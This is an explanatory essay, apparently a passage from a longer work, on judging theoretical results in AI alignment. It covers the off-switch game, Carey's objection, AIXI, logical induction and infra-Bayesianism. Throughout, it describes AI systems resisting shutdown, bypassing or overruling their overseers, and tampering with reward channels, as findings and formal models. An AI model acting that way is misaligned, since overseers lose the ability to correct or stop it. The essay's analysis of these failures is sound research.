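# What Counts as a Good Theoretical Result in AI Alignment Research

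## What a theorem about an AI system claims, and where it can go wrong

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Most of it is experimental work in which researchers train a model, examine it and publish what went wrong. In the smaller, mathematical part, a researcher describes a simplified AI system, proves that it must or cannot behave in a certain way, and then has to decide what the proof implies for the systems that companies train. People in the field mostly disagree about whether the simplified system resembles a real one and whether the result is good enough to build on, and seldom about whether the proof is correct.

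### Why alignment research leans on theory

An engineer can test whether a program is safe by running it, then use its failures to repair the design. A scientist can run an experiment that might contradict a hypothesis. Both methods work on today's AI. For example, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into software tasks 63,000 times across seven current models. The models failed to comply in between 0.8% and 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

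The systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet. They would be more capable than the people overseeing them and able to do irreversible damage. Experiments on current models are evidence about such systems only if there is a further argument that the two will behave alike. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses the study of shutdown resistance that he considers the most comprehensive. The study set thirteen models to work through maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. None of these models could have caused significant harm, so the study does not show what a model would do when it could. Trial and error on the more capable systems is also a problem, because if the first failure is catastrophic, there will be no chance to try another design.

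Alignment researchers borrow methods from theoretical computer science, where people routinely prove things about programs that nobody has written. For example, they can prove that a problem is hard for every possible algorithm, or that a whole family of proof techniques will never settle a question. Impossibility proofs in toy settings matter for alignment because a task that is impossible in an easy version is also impossible in any harder version that contains the easy one. But a robot guaranteed to behave well in a toy world may behave badly in ours, so anyone who wants to use the guarantee has to argue that it still holds despite the differences.

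### From a worry to a theorem: the off-switch game

Producing a usable result takes four steps. A researcher starts with an informal worry, states it formally, proves something about the formal statement, and then makes a *mapping*, which is a claim that the objects and assumptions in the theorem correspond to a particular real system. A proof checker, a program that verifies a formal proof line by line, checks only the proof, so the other three steps rest on human judgement.

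The off-switch problem shows all four. The informal worry is that an AI with almost any goal will do better at that goal if nobody switches it off, and so has a reason to disable its switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Even this version, which sounds nearly self-evident, has gaps. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several goals at once, and that some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may count against resisting shutdown.

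*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally models a robot considering one action, which is worth some amount U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's payoff is the same as the human's. The robot moves first and has three options: it can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

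This step already involves choices that affect the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the formal statement treated the human's press as a random event, the robot would never gain by waiting, because waiting would only give it a weighted average of the values of acting and being off. In their game, the robot gains by deferring because the press carries information about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) formalises the same story as a game in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one, partly because an earlier reformulation had oddly represented an irrational human as somebody who *minimises* her own utility.

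Now the proof. Assume that the human chooses perfectly: she allows the action when U is zero or more, and presses the switch when U is negative. If the robot defers, the outcome is worth U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, or max(U, 0) for short. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U, which is what acting yields, and at least as large as 0, which is what switching off yields. An inequality that holds in every case also holds on average, so

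E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E is the expected value under the robot's probabilities. Deferring is never worse than the better of the other two options. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, deferring is strictly better.

Some numbers help. Let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
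|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability p | 10(1 − p) | −20p | 8 − 12p |

Acting yields 8 − 4 = 4. Deferring to a perfect human yields 8, because she blocks the bad case and allows the good one. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that her veto avoids, 0.2 × 20.

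In the published paper, the proof of a corollary about a robot that is certain of U appears to swap the two cases of a formula, an error that a proof checker would catch. If the robot knows that an action is worth −20 and the human allows it half the time, deferring is worth −10. That is 10 worse than switching off, but the printed formula gives deferring an advantage of +10. Swapping the cases back fixes the formula, and the corollary still holds. The error has no bearing on how real robots behave. Line-by-line checking usually finds errors of this sort, and it doesn't test whether a theorem applies to real robots.

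Problems first arise in mapping the game on to a real AI system. The robot in the game is an *idealised agent*, a mathematical stand-in for an AI system that always picks the option with the highest expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, accepts this description for the sake of argument but concedes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. The game also assumes that the robot is already trying to maximise the human's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a machine a difficult open problem in its own right. A developer would have to solve that problem before applying the theorem to a real product.

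### Assumptions written down and assumptions left unsaid

An assumption, or premise, is a condition that a theorem needs. It is *explicit* if the statement includes it and *implicit* if the proof, or somebody's use of the theorem, relies on it without stating it. The off-switch theorem has one prominent explicit assumption, the perfect human, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relaxed in the same paper. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler an off switch.

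The last row of the table shows the effect of human error. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability p whether the action is good or bad, she vetoes the good action with probability p and allows the bad one with probability p, so deferring yields 0.8 × 10(1 − p) − 0.2 × 20p = 8 − 12p. At p = 1/3 this equals 4, and deferring no longer has an advantage. If p is below 1/3, a press of the switch is enough evidence for the robot to expect the action to do more harm than good, but if p is higher, the robot would still expect the action to do more good than harm.

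The one-third threshold depends heavily on how confident the robot is. If the probability of the good case rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the threshold falls to about 2%. Neth gives a similar example with an AI assistant that may book a hotel, where the value of the booking is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average and deferring to a human who never errs is worth 40.5, so an error rate of around 1.2% is enough to eliminate the advantage of deferring.

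A flat error rate is cruder than the noise model in the original paper, where the human errs less often as the stakes rise. For a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of deferring as

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Δ rises with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good sense, and falls with the robot's confidence multiplied by the chance of being overruled. The paper therefore does not claim that the robot will defer to just any human, though a reader who remembers only the first theorem could think it does.

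The implicit assumptions took longer to find. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) introduces its search for them with the remark "Where there's a proof there's also an assumption." (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a wider family of games in which a human and a robot share a payoff that only the human knows. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction and shutdown.) One implicit assumption is that asking carries no penalty. In the original paper's payoff table, an action is worth the same whether or not the robot asked first. In the worked example, a penalty of 4 per question would cancel the advantage of asking, and a household robot that sought approval before touching each cup would quickly accumulate such penalties.

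The game also lasts a single round. Freedman and Gleave extend it to a hundred rounds with two possible actions. When the human rejects one action and tells the robot to shut down, the robot does better to stay on and propose the other action in the next round. They then restore deference by giving the human a third reply, "wait", so that she can reject a proposal without ordering a shutdown. Since small changes to the game broke the result and then restored it, they conclude that one should be wary of expecting such results to carry over to complex systems.

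*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files that is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has, and only the human knows which version her computer runs. Code for the old version is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails gracefully. Code for the new version is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the assistant always asks, the human does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 7/4. The best joint plan therefore has the assistant bypass the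 human half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they share every goal. This matters when applying off-switch theorems to real systems, because the AI systems that people most want to be able to switch off are the ones likely to know things their overseers do not.

Neth points out that the case for deference also depends on an assumption about how the robot views itself. The case resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will revise its probabilities by the standard rule, conditionalization. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should assign some probability to getting it wrong. Neth argues that any such probability makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation, though the argument does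 not establish how often such situations would arise. His distinction between learning and deferring seems more damaging to the case for deference. A robot that listens and then decides for itself keeps all its options, while one that defers gives some up. With p = 0.4 in the worked example, listening and then deciding is worth 4 and deferring only 3.2, so the robot would listen to the human and then go ahead whatever the human said.

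Pessimistic theorems need the same inspection. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six stated conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether anybody tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural remedies work by denying that condition. Because Thornley stated it explicitly, critics can see which assumption to challenge.

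### Carey's objection

The most serious objection to the off-switch theorem came within a year. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) did not dispute the human's competence but asked what happens if the programmers made a mistake in the robot.

If a programmer drops a minus sign in the earlier example, the robot's reward model puts the bad case at +20. The robot then calculates that acting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. It expects a sensible human to approve every time, and it treats any refusal as a slip. If it allows for even a tiny chance of slips, it values deferring at a little below 12, so it acts. It does this even if the human is flawless, although for her acting is still worth 4 and deferring 8.

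A wrong prior, or starting probability, does similar damage even when the rewards are correct. Suppose the robot assigns the good case a probability of 0.99 when the right value is 0.8, and the human errs one time in twenty. The robot computes an expected reward of 9.7 for acting and about 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. With the correct prior, the figures are 4 for acting and 7.4 for deferring, so it should defer.

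Carey's own model has the same structure. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. In 10% of cases its reward function contains a sign error, so it counts the −50 as a large gain. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5% of the time whatever the human orders, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, that average is always negative. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can secure an average of 0.9, but only if the robot cannot avoid the situation in which she can press it.

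None of this refutes the theorem. Carey himself says the theorem fails to apply because it needs a robot with correct probabilities about what the human wants, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed misspecified models as a topic for future work. Freedman and Gleave remark that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that to the best of their knowledge the game's designers never thought it would survive the errors Carey introduced. This is a fair defence of the designers, but a weaker defence of anyone who wants to rely on the result. People want an off switch mainly for when something else in the machine has gone wrong, and that is when the assumption of a correct model is most likely to be false. Neth makes the same point, arguing that the game was attractive because nobody would need to write down human preferences correctly, but now somebody has to write down a correct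 prior over them, which is presumably just as hard.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over robots that sometimes overrule their owners. Smitha Milli and her co-authors consider this behavior a feature, while Carey considers it a bug. Overruling an owner's mistakes makes her better off if the robot's model of her is right, but if the model is wrong, she can no longer correct the robot. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that works even when the rest of the system contains large errors and that the robot has no incentive to remove. The theorem would then have to assume the correctness of a short piece of code instead of the robot's entire prior.

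### Where the views part

How much these problems matter for the off-switch theorem depends on what the theorem is for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model that stands in for many messier situations. The theorem succeeds in explaining why uncertainty about a goal can make a machine accept correction, and the later papers mostly examine how widely that explanation applies. Russell, a co-author, also saw it as a step towards "provably beneficial" AI. Neth judges it by that standard, which a robot that defers only most of the time does not meet.

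Researchers also differ over which assumptions are acceptable. Neth describes the choice as a dilemma, because strong assumptions yield interesting guarantees about agents that may never exist, while little can be proved from assumptions weak enough to cover realistic agents. Some theorists will assume unlimited computing power, which no machine has, if it lets them isolate one difficulty at a time. Others accept only assumptions that can be tested on the system in question. Sceptics doubt that the word "utility" refers to anything in a trained neural network, so they think relaxing the assumptions one by one doesn't address the problem.

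A researcher's *stopping rule* is the test they use to decide that a result is good enough to move on from. Someone who wanted to understand the mechanism could have stopped at the first theorem in 2016. Someone who wanted a guarantee for a particular machine would still be working, because nobody has shown that the assumptions hold for any particular machine. Someone who stops only when nobody can describe a plausible way for the method to end in disaster would have had to start again in 2017, when Carey described a robot with a missing minus sign.

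## The theory-first view: solve the idealised problem before the real one

Some researchers would count Carey's example of the missing minus sign as progress. Before the off-switch game, the worry about off switches was an informal remark about fetching coffee. Two papers later, researchers could state the condition the robot had to meet and calculate the damage when it didn't. On the theory-first view, the main use of a theorem in alignment is to remove this kind of confusion, and a guarantee for a particular machine comes much later, if at all.

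The view developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that was studying the dangers of advanced AI before deep learning became popular. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose work MIRI supported, has since based her own research programme on it.

### Unlimited computing power as a test of understanding

MIRI chose its research problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. One way to simplify a problem is *unbounded analysis*, which means solving it first as if computing power were unlimited, then turning to real machines.

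The standard example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last and moves in chess do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. No computer could run it, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 47 years later. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what work a chess program had to do. The essay *unbounded analysis* concludes that someone who cannot write a program to solve a problem, even with an impossibly large computer, is still confused about what the problem is.

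Part of this argument is certainly correct, since an unlimited computer can run anything that an ordinary one can. But it doesn't follow that the unlimited version of a problem is the best place to start. Some critics suspect that starting there draws attention to the wrong questions, which seem fundamental only to a theorist who pictures intelligence as a search through all possible programs.

MIRI's example of an unsolved problem is how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to get a high score from an indestructible box that displays pictures, asks questions about them and marks the answers, programmers would know how to do it in principle. The computer would treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict what it has observed, weight the rest by simplicity, and take the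 actions with the highest predicted score. It would need only the predicted score, not an understanding of how each hypothesis represents the world. (If the box were destructible, the best plan would probably be to break it open and tamper with the score.) To make diamond, the computer would have to identify what represents carbon atoms in its hypotheses, and keep the same goal after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. MIRI did not know how to write that program for any computer, however powerful.

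A developer today would more likely ask a trained language model for diamonds in English. That avoids defining diamond in code, but the developer still can't show that the model is pursuing diamond rather than something that has so far correlated with it.

MIRI also appeals to history. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation before computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability a firm foundation after centuries of work by mathematicians whose reasoning had led to paradoxes. These cases show that foundations can come first, but not how often, since the list contains only successes.

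### Rockets and cannonballs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, explained the approach through a fictional dialogue set in a world where people have learned to build aeroplanes by trial and error but have neither calculus nor a law of gravity. One speaker proposes to point a vehicle at the Moon and steer as needed. The other is trying to work out how fast a cannonball must travel to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. She knows that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. She works on the problem because anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find it easy, and nobody can solve it yet.

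In AI, the corresponding problem, *tiling agents*, is to describe the simplest agent that would build a successor with the same goals. An easy answer is to let the agent simulate its successor exactly and check what it does. But the agent would then have to be larger than its successor, so each generation would be weaker than the last, which defeats the purpose. *Unbounded analysis* therefore adds a requirement that the agent approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. A second attempt has the agent search for logical proofs about its successor, again with unlimited computing power, and researchers do get stuck on this version. An objector might say that the difficulty comes from using logic where a real agent would use probabilities. *Unbounded analysis* replies that the objector can then show how probabilities remove it.

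The same essay warns that such work can go wrong in two ways. A theorist can simplify away the confusing part, as exact simulation does here, or hide it in a symbol, for instance by adding a term for "the value of all effects on the agent's own hardware" without explaining how to compute it. In both cases the paper is suspiciously easy to write. Running code would often expose such mistakes, but nobody can run a program that needs unlimited computing power, so the theorist has to notice them while working out the theory.

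Theory-first researchers are trying to improve the odds of a good outcome, not to guarantee one. Yudkowsky's rocket scientist says no theorem will assure her that a real rocket will arrive. She wants to raise the chance from about zero to something above zero. Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, makes the same point about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He asks people who imagine launching such a system why they would be at least 50% confident of a good result, and adds that asking for a proof would be crazy. It is therefore no objection to MIRI that theorems can't guarantee good outcomes, but the theorems might not improve the odds at all, which is a more serious objection.

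The rocket story explains MIRI's position but gives little reason to believe it. Rockets obey a few simple laws, and sceptics doubt that agency does. Also, someone who can plot a course to the Moon has most of what the trip requires, whereas someone who can aim an AI still has to decide where to aim it. The real Moon landing fits both camps' views, because it succeeded on the first crewed attempt, which required theory, but only after much trial and error on easier flights.

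### What Kosoy wants theorems for

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda uses the mathematics of learning, which covers what a learner can find out about an unknown environment and how much data it needs. She wants a definition of an agent broad enough to cover humans as well as machines, partly because an AI needs a model of humans to learn their values.

In an online exchange, Kosoy said her theorems would rest on general assumptions about the world and people, and that she did not hope to prove theorems about specific datasets. One such assumption is locality, that things directly affect only what is near them. Another is the separation of scales, which lets an astronomer predict a planet's orbit without tracking its atoms. She also listed limits on computational complexity, simple fundamental laws, and humans being approximately rational, for some definition of rational. She expected the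 resulting insights to be mostly qualitative, with some becoming quantitative when combined with experiments. She conceded that the theory would be only as good as its assumptions, and that an attack the theory did not account for could still succeed.

Kosoy's critic agreed that stating theorems about such systems was necessary but thought it nowhere near sufficient. The critic argued that proving anything about a very large model was far beyond the state of the art, that human biases were hard to formalise, and that a proof about a simple approximation could not guarantee the behaviour of a large network. Kosoy answered that designers could choose architectures that make proofs easier, and that some properties hold across many architectures. She added that a system might have a small rigorous part that requires the untrusted part to prove its proposals safe before they are carried out. In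 the end, the two disagreed mainly about how much this approach could achieve.

In the exchange, Kosoy also describes the order in which she thinks the work should happen. Theoretical models come first, followed by phenomenological models, which combine theory with experimental results. Engineers then build the system, tracking each difference between model and reality and making sure it is small or irrelevant. Testing comes next, with formal verification as one method among many, and each stage leads to corrections in the earlier ones. Under this plan, connecting the theorem to the machine is a stage of work with people assigned to it, whereas the off-switch literature mostly left it to the reader.

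Kosoy described to Will Petillo three ways theory might affect real systems. Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning, or at least well-supported conjectures like those cryptographers rely on, and combine it with the theory of agents. They might design a new kind of AI that they understand from the start. Or they might reason by analogy, as they did with deep Q-learning, which has no full theory but copies a simpler algorithm that does. The third route requires the least mathematics but leaves the largest gap in the argument, because somebody still has to explain why the two algorithms are alike in the respect that matters for safety.

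She argues that this should be done now, instead of collecting data and fitting theories to it later, because nobody can safely extend a trend without knowing what produces it. Behaviour may change abruptly beyond the measured range, or developers may switch to a different algorithm. She compares this with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. With only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, people could argue forever about whether the trend would continue. She says AI researchers are now in that position.

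The argument gives her a reason to prefer very general assumptions. A regularity measured in this year's networks may vanish with next year's method, but locality will still be true. But the argument doesn't show that a theory built on such assumptions would be detailed enough to predict the abrupt change.

Kosoy acknowledges a large gap in the first of her three routes. Theorists have proved that some learning problems are intractable for every algorithm, even when a neural network could represent the right answer perfectly. Yet networks keep succeeding on text, sound and images, so the world must have some property that makes it learnable. She suspects that this property involves the way complex things divide into parts, an idea related to the conjecture that different learners arrive at the same "natural abstractions". Nobody has stated the property precisely, so that route still lacks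 its main premise.

### AIXI: an optimality theorem that excluded nothing

The programme starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI has unlimited computing power and entertains every computable environment as a hypothesis. Each environment ν gets a positive weight w(ν), larger for environments that a shorter program can describe. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action after any history of observations and rewards. If V_ν(π) is the reward that π can expect in environment ν, AIXI follows the policy that maximises

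V(π) = Σ w(ν) · V_ν(π).

*Unbounded analysis* calls AIXI a watershed for alignment because it was the first fully specified agent of this kind, which let people point for the first time to exactly where such an agent fails to share human values. AIXI maximises whatever arrives on its reward channel. Kosoy calls it perfect in the sense of powerful, but says it would be very unsafe.

In 2002 Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that AIXI's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof takes a few lines. If such a policy existed, its weighted average V would be higher than AIXI's, because every environment has positive weight. That is impossible, because AIXI's policy has the highest V by definition.

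Thirteen years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. This includes a policy that always presses the left button. A rival that beats it in some environment must press the right button after some sequence of observations. Another environment can produce the same sequence, then give full reward forever to an agent that presses left and nothing to one that presses right. The rival does worse there, so it does not Pareto dominate the original policy. A short script can specify this environment, so it is computable and belongs to the class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls such constructions "buddy environments" and extends the result to policies that act at random.

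Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal was correct, and he had described Pareto optimality only as a necessary condition for being optimal. But every policy meets that condition, so the result didn't show how good AIXI was. It took another theorem to establish this, because a proof checker would have accepted the first one and nobody can run AIXI to test it by experiment.

Leike and Hutter found a second defect, in AIXI's starting weights. These depend on program length, which in turn depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine. For pure prediction the choice matters little, since changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. It matters more for an agent, which sees only the results of its own actions. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct weights under which AIXI almost never departs from that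 policy. These weights favour an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and this punishing environment has ten times the weight of everything else combined, the agent expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from deviating. It therefore follows the policy if doing so is worth more than 0.1. While it does, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so the odds stay at ten to one however long it runs, and the agent never learns that the punishment was imaginary.

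These weights look contrived, but requiring a natural programming language can't yet exclude them, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of one. Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight and concluded that their results undermine every existing optimality claim for AIXI, although it might still serve as a standard for AI relative to a chosen language. They point to remedies that change the agent, such as adding deliberate exploration, so that it sometimes tries the forbidden action, or making it optimistic about what it hasn't tried.

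Kosoy treats AIXI's other shortcomings as research problems. AIXI is uncomputable, so she wants a "frugal" prior that covers a wide range of phenomena and still allows efficient learning. Its goals refer only to what it observes, so she wants goals about things it cannot observe directly, which the diamond machine would also need. She wants bounds on how much data a learner needs. AIXI also assumes that the true environment is among its hypotheses, and she uses infra-Bayesianism to avoid that assumption.

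### Logical induction: a guarantee with no date

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a reasoner can't be less sure of a conclusion than of a statement that implies it, so an ideal reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't computed the digit should be less sure of φ than that. This matters for theories of AI because any real system will have to act before it has worked out all the consequences of what it knows.

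For decades, researchers couldn't say what would count as a solution, so they listed properties a good reasoner should have. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) derived many of those properties from one criterion. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited amount.

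Suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for every large n. A trader who sells one share in each claim makes 50 cents about nine times in ten and loses 50 cents otherwise, for an average profit of 40 cents. These profits would grow without limit, which the criterion forbids, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. Similarly, if the reasoner is certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, a trader can sell one share in each claim for $2 in total and pay out at most $1. To stop losing money on such pairs, the reasoner has to learn that the two claims exclude each other, often long before it can run the program.

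Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. That was an achievement by the standards of the field, where at least one earlier proposal turned out to have no computable approximation. Their work also shows the theory-first view at its strongest, because it turned a long list of intuitions into a single definition that other people can use in proofs.

The guarantee is *asymptotic*, meaning it holds in the limit of time and may not constrain the reasoner's prices on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you change its prices on finitely many days. The reasoner could therefore quote nonsense prices for the first billion days and still satisfy the criterion. Every real system runs for a finite number of days, so a developer could not use the criterion alone to certify anything about a real system.

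The paper calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and lists three defects: it wastes computing power, its known rates of convergence are poor, and it doesn't decide anything, not even what to think about next. Other work has addressed the last two defects, but not the waste of computing power. Kosoy pointed Petillo to later work by Caspar Oesterheld and Abram Demski, who proved guarantees for algorithms that make *decisions* using something like a prediction market. Kosoy's own programme requires bounds on how much data a learner needs, which addresses the problem of rates, though for different algorithms.

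### Infra-Bayesianism: when the truth is not on the list

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its confidence between them as evidence comes in. If the true environment is in the set and has positive probability, theorems show that the learner's predictions come to match what happens under the actions it takes. These theorems don't apply when the true environment isn't in the set, which is called *non-realizability*.

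*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, part of a series introducing Kosoy's framework, shows the effect with coin flips. A learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. By Laplace's rule, it should predict heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. If heads and tails in fact alternate, the prediction settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but does little harm. Suppose instead that the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on). After seven flips the learner has seen five heads and predicts another with probability 6/9, or two-thirds, but the next eight flips are all tails. It takes three of those tails to bring the prediction back to 1/2. The next run takes five heads to do this and the one after takes eleven tails, so the error persists however much data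 the learner sees.

A richer set of hypotheses would include doubling runs, but no set is rich enough for the real world. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, whereas the world contains the agent and much else. For the same reason, an agent can't have a perfect model of itself, or of anyone who has a perfect model of it. This is a particular problem for alignment theory because many of its hardest cases involve agents that modify themselves or predict one another.

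A reader of the series objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function reports either the size of the largest fully connected group in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, yet one query can distinguish them. If all n points in the submitted network are connected to each other, the first function returns n and the second returns 1. The reply accepted the example but called it contrived, because it is very hard to believe that any set of hypotheses can be written down, is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

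Kosoy came to this problem by thinking about uncertainty over mathematics and puzzles about predictors, and only later described it as non-realizability. The fix she developed with Alex Appel changes what counts as a hypothesis. She explained it to Daniel Filan using an infinite string of bits in which the even-numbered bits are always zero and the odd ones follow no pattern the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, and averaging many such hypotheses still gives definite predictions. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, here all those in which the even bits are zero. It describes one aspect of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent assigns prior probabilities to many such sets and judges each action by its worst expected result within each set.

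The worst-case rule is most useful against an opponent who can predict the agent. In an example from the same series, there are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega, an excellent predictor, picks one of them to put to Bob, a Bayesian, who may bet on the answer or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Whatever probabilities Bob holds, once he hears the question, at least one answer seems at least 50% likely to him. Betting on that answer seems worth at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, so he bets. But Omega foresees his answers and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average he loses 47.5 cents a round (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475).

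Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose. For any betting plan, her set of distributions includes one under which she loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Declining is worth zero under all of them, so she declines. The drawback is that if Omega were picking questions by tossing a coin, she would turn down a profitable bet until she learned that it was doing so.

Kosoy says the framework also handles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it expects the player to leave behind a smaller sum in a second box. She treats such puzzles as cases of non-realizability, because the player can't simulate a predictor that is simulating the player.

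The repair weakens the old assumption but doesn't remove it. The true environment no longer has to match a hypothesis exactly, but it must still fall inside one of the sets for the agent to benefit. Kosoy and Appel first used plain sets of distributions, but found that the obvious way to update them, revising each distribution separately, could make an agent abandon a plan it had been right to adopt. They moved to more general mathematical objects to keep the agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plan.

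### When to move on

*Unbounded analysis* comes closest to stating the view's stopping rule. When a solution seems unsatisfactory, the theorist should state exactly what is wrong with it as a new requirement, then look for a solution that meets that requirement too. A result is good enough to move on from once its remaining defect has been stated as a precise problem. By this test, researchers could move on from AIXI once they had turned the objection that it assumes the truth is on its list of hypotheses into a mathematical question, and from plain sets of distributions once they had done the same with the failure of updating.

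The rule guards against vagueness and lets theorists openly publish results they know to be impractical. It is much less helpful for choosing what to work on. A defect can be precise and still have no bearing on any machine that will be built, as might be true of the tiling problem if it is a by-product of using logic. Each answer also raises further questions, and the rule doesn't measure whether those questions are getting closer to real systems. Finding the defect can also be slow, as it was in the 13 years between Hutter's theorem and the discovery that every policy satisfies it.

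The recent work on infra-Bayesianism is partly an effort to recruit people who can do it. MIRI commissioned the introductory series, and a group called CORAL took it over. Instalments in May and August 2025 covered reinforcement learning and the conditions under which an infra-Bayesian agent can learn, and another formalised Newcomb-like problems. Lectures on learning theory for alignment researchers followed in October 2025, and discussion on Kosoy's page still linked to the series in April 2026. The series' opening argument uses examples of coins and bets, not trained networks. Kosoy told Petillo that the shortage of theorists was the main bottleneck. She planned a group to run experiments alongside her theory but had not yet started it.

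MIRI itself has largely turned to public outreach and policy, because its leaders think advanced AI will arrive before the theory does. Kosoy told Petillo that she expected to have several decades. She argued that even if the policy work delays dangerous systems, somebody has to use the extra time to develop the theory.

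## The guarantee view: prove safety relative to a model of the world

Kosoy suggested that a system might have a small rigorous part that makes the untrusted part prove its proposals safe before anyone carries them out. Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, built a research programme around a similar idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want a proof about one system in one setting, which the theory-first view leaves for later. They don't wait for a general theory of agents or need to know what goes on inside the AI.

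### World model, specification and verifier

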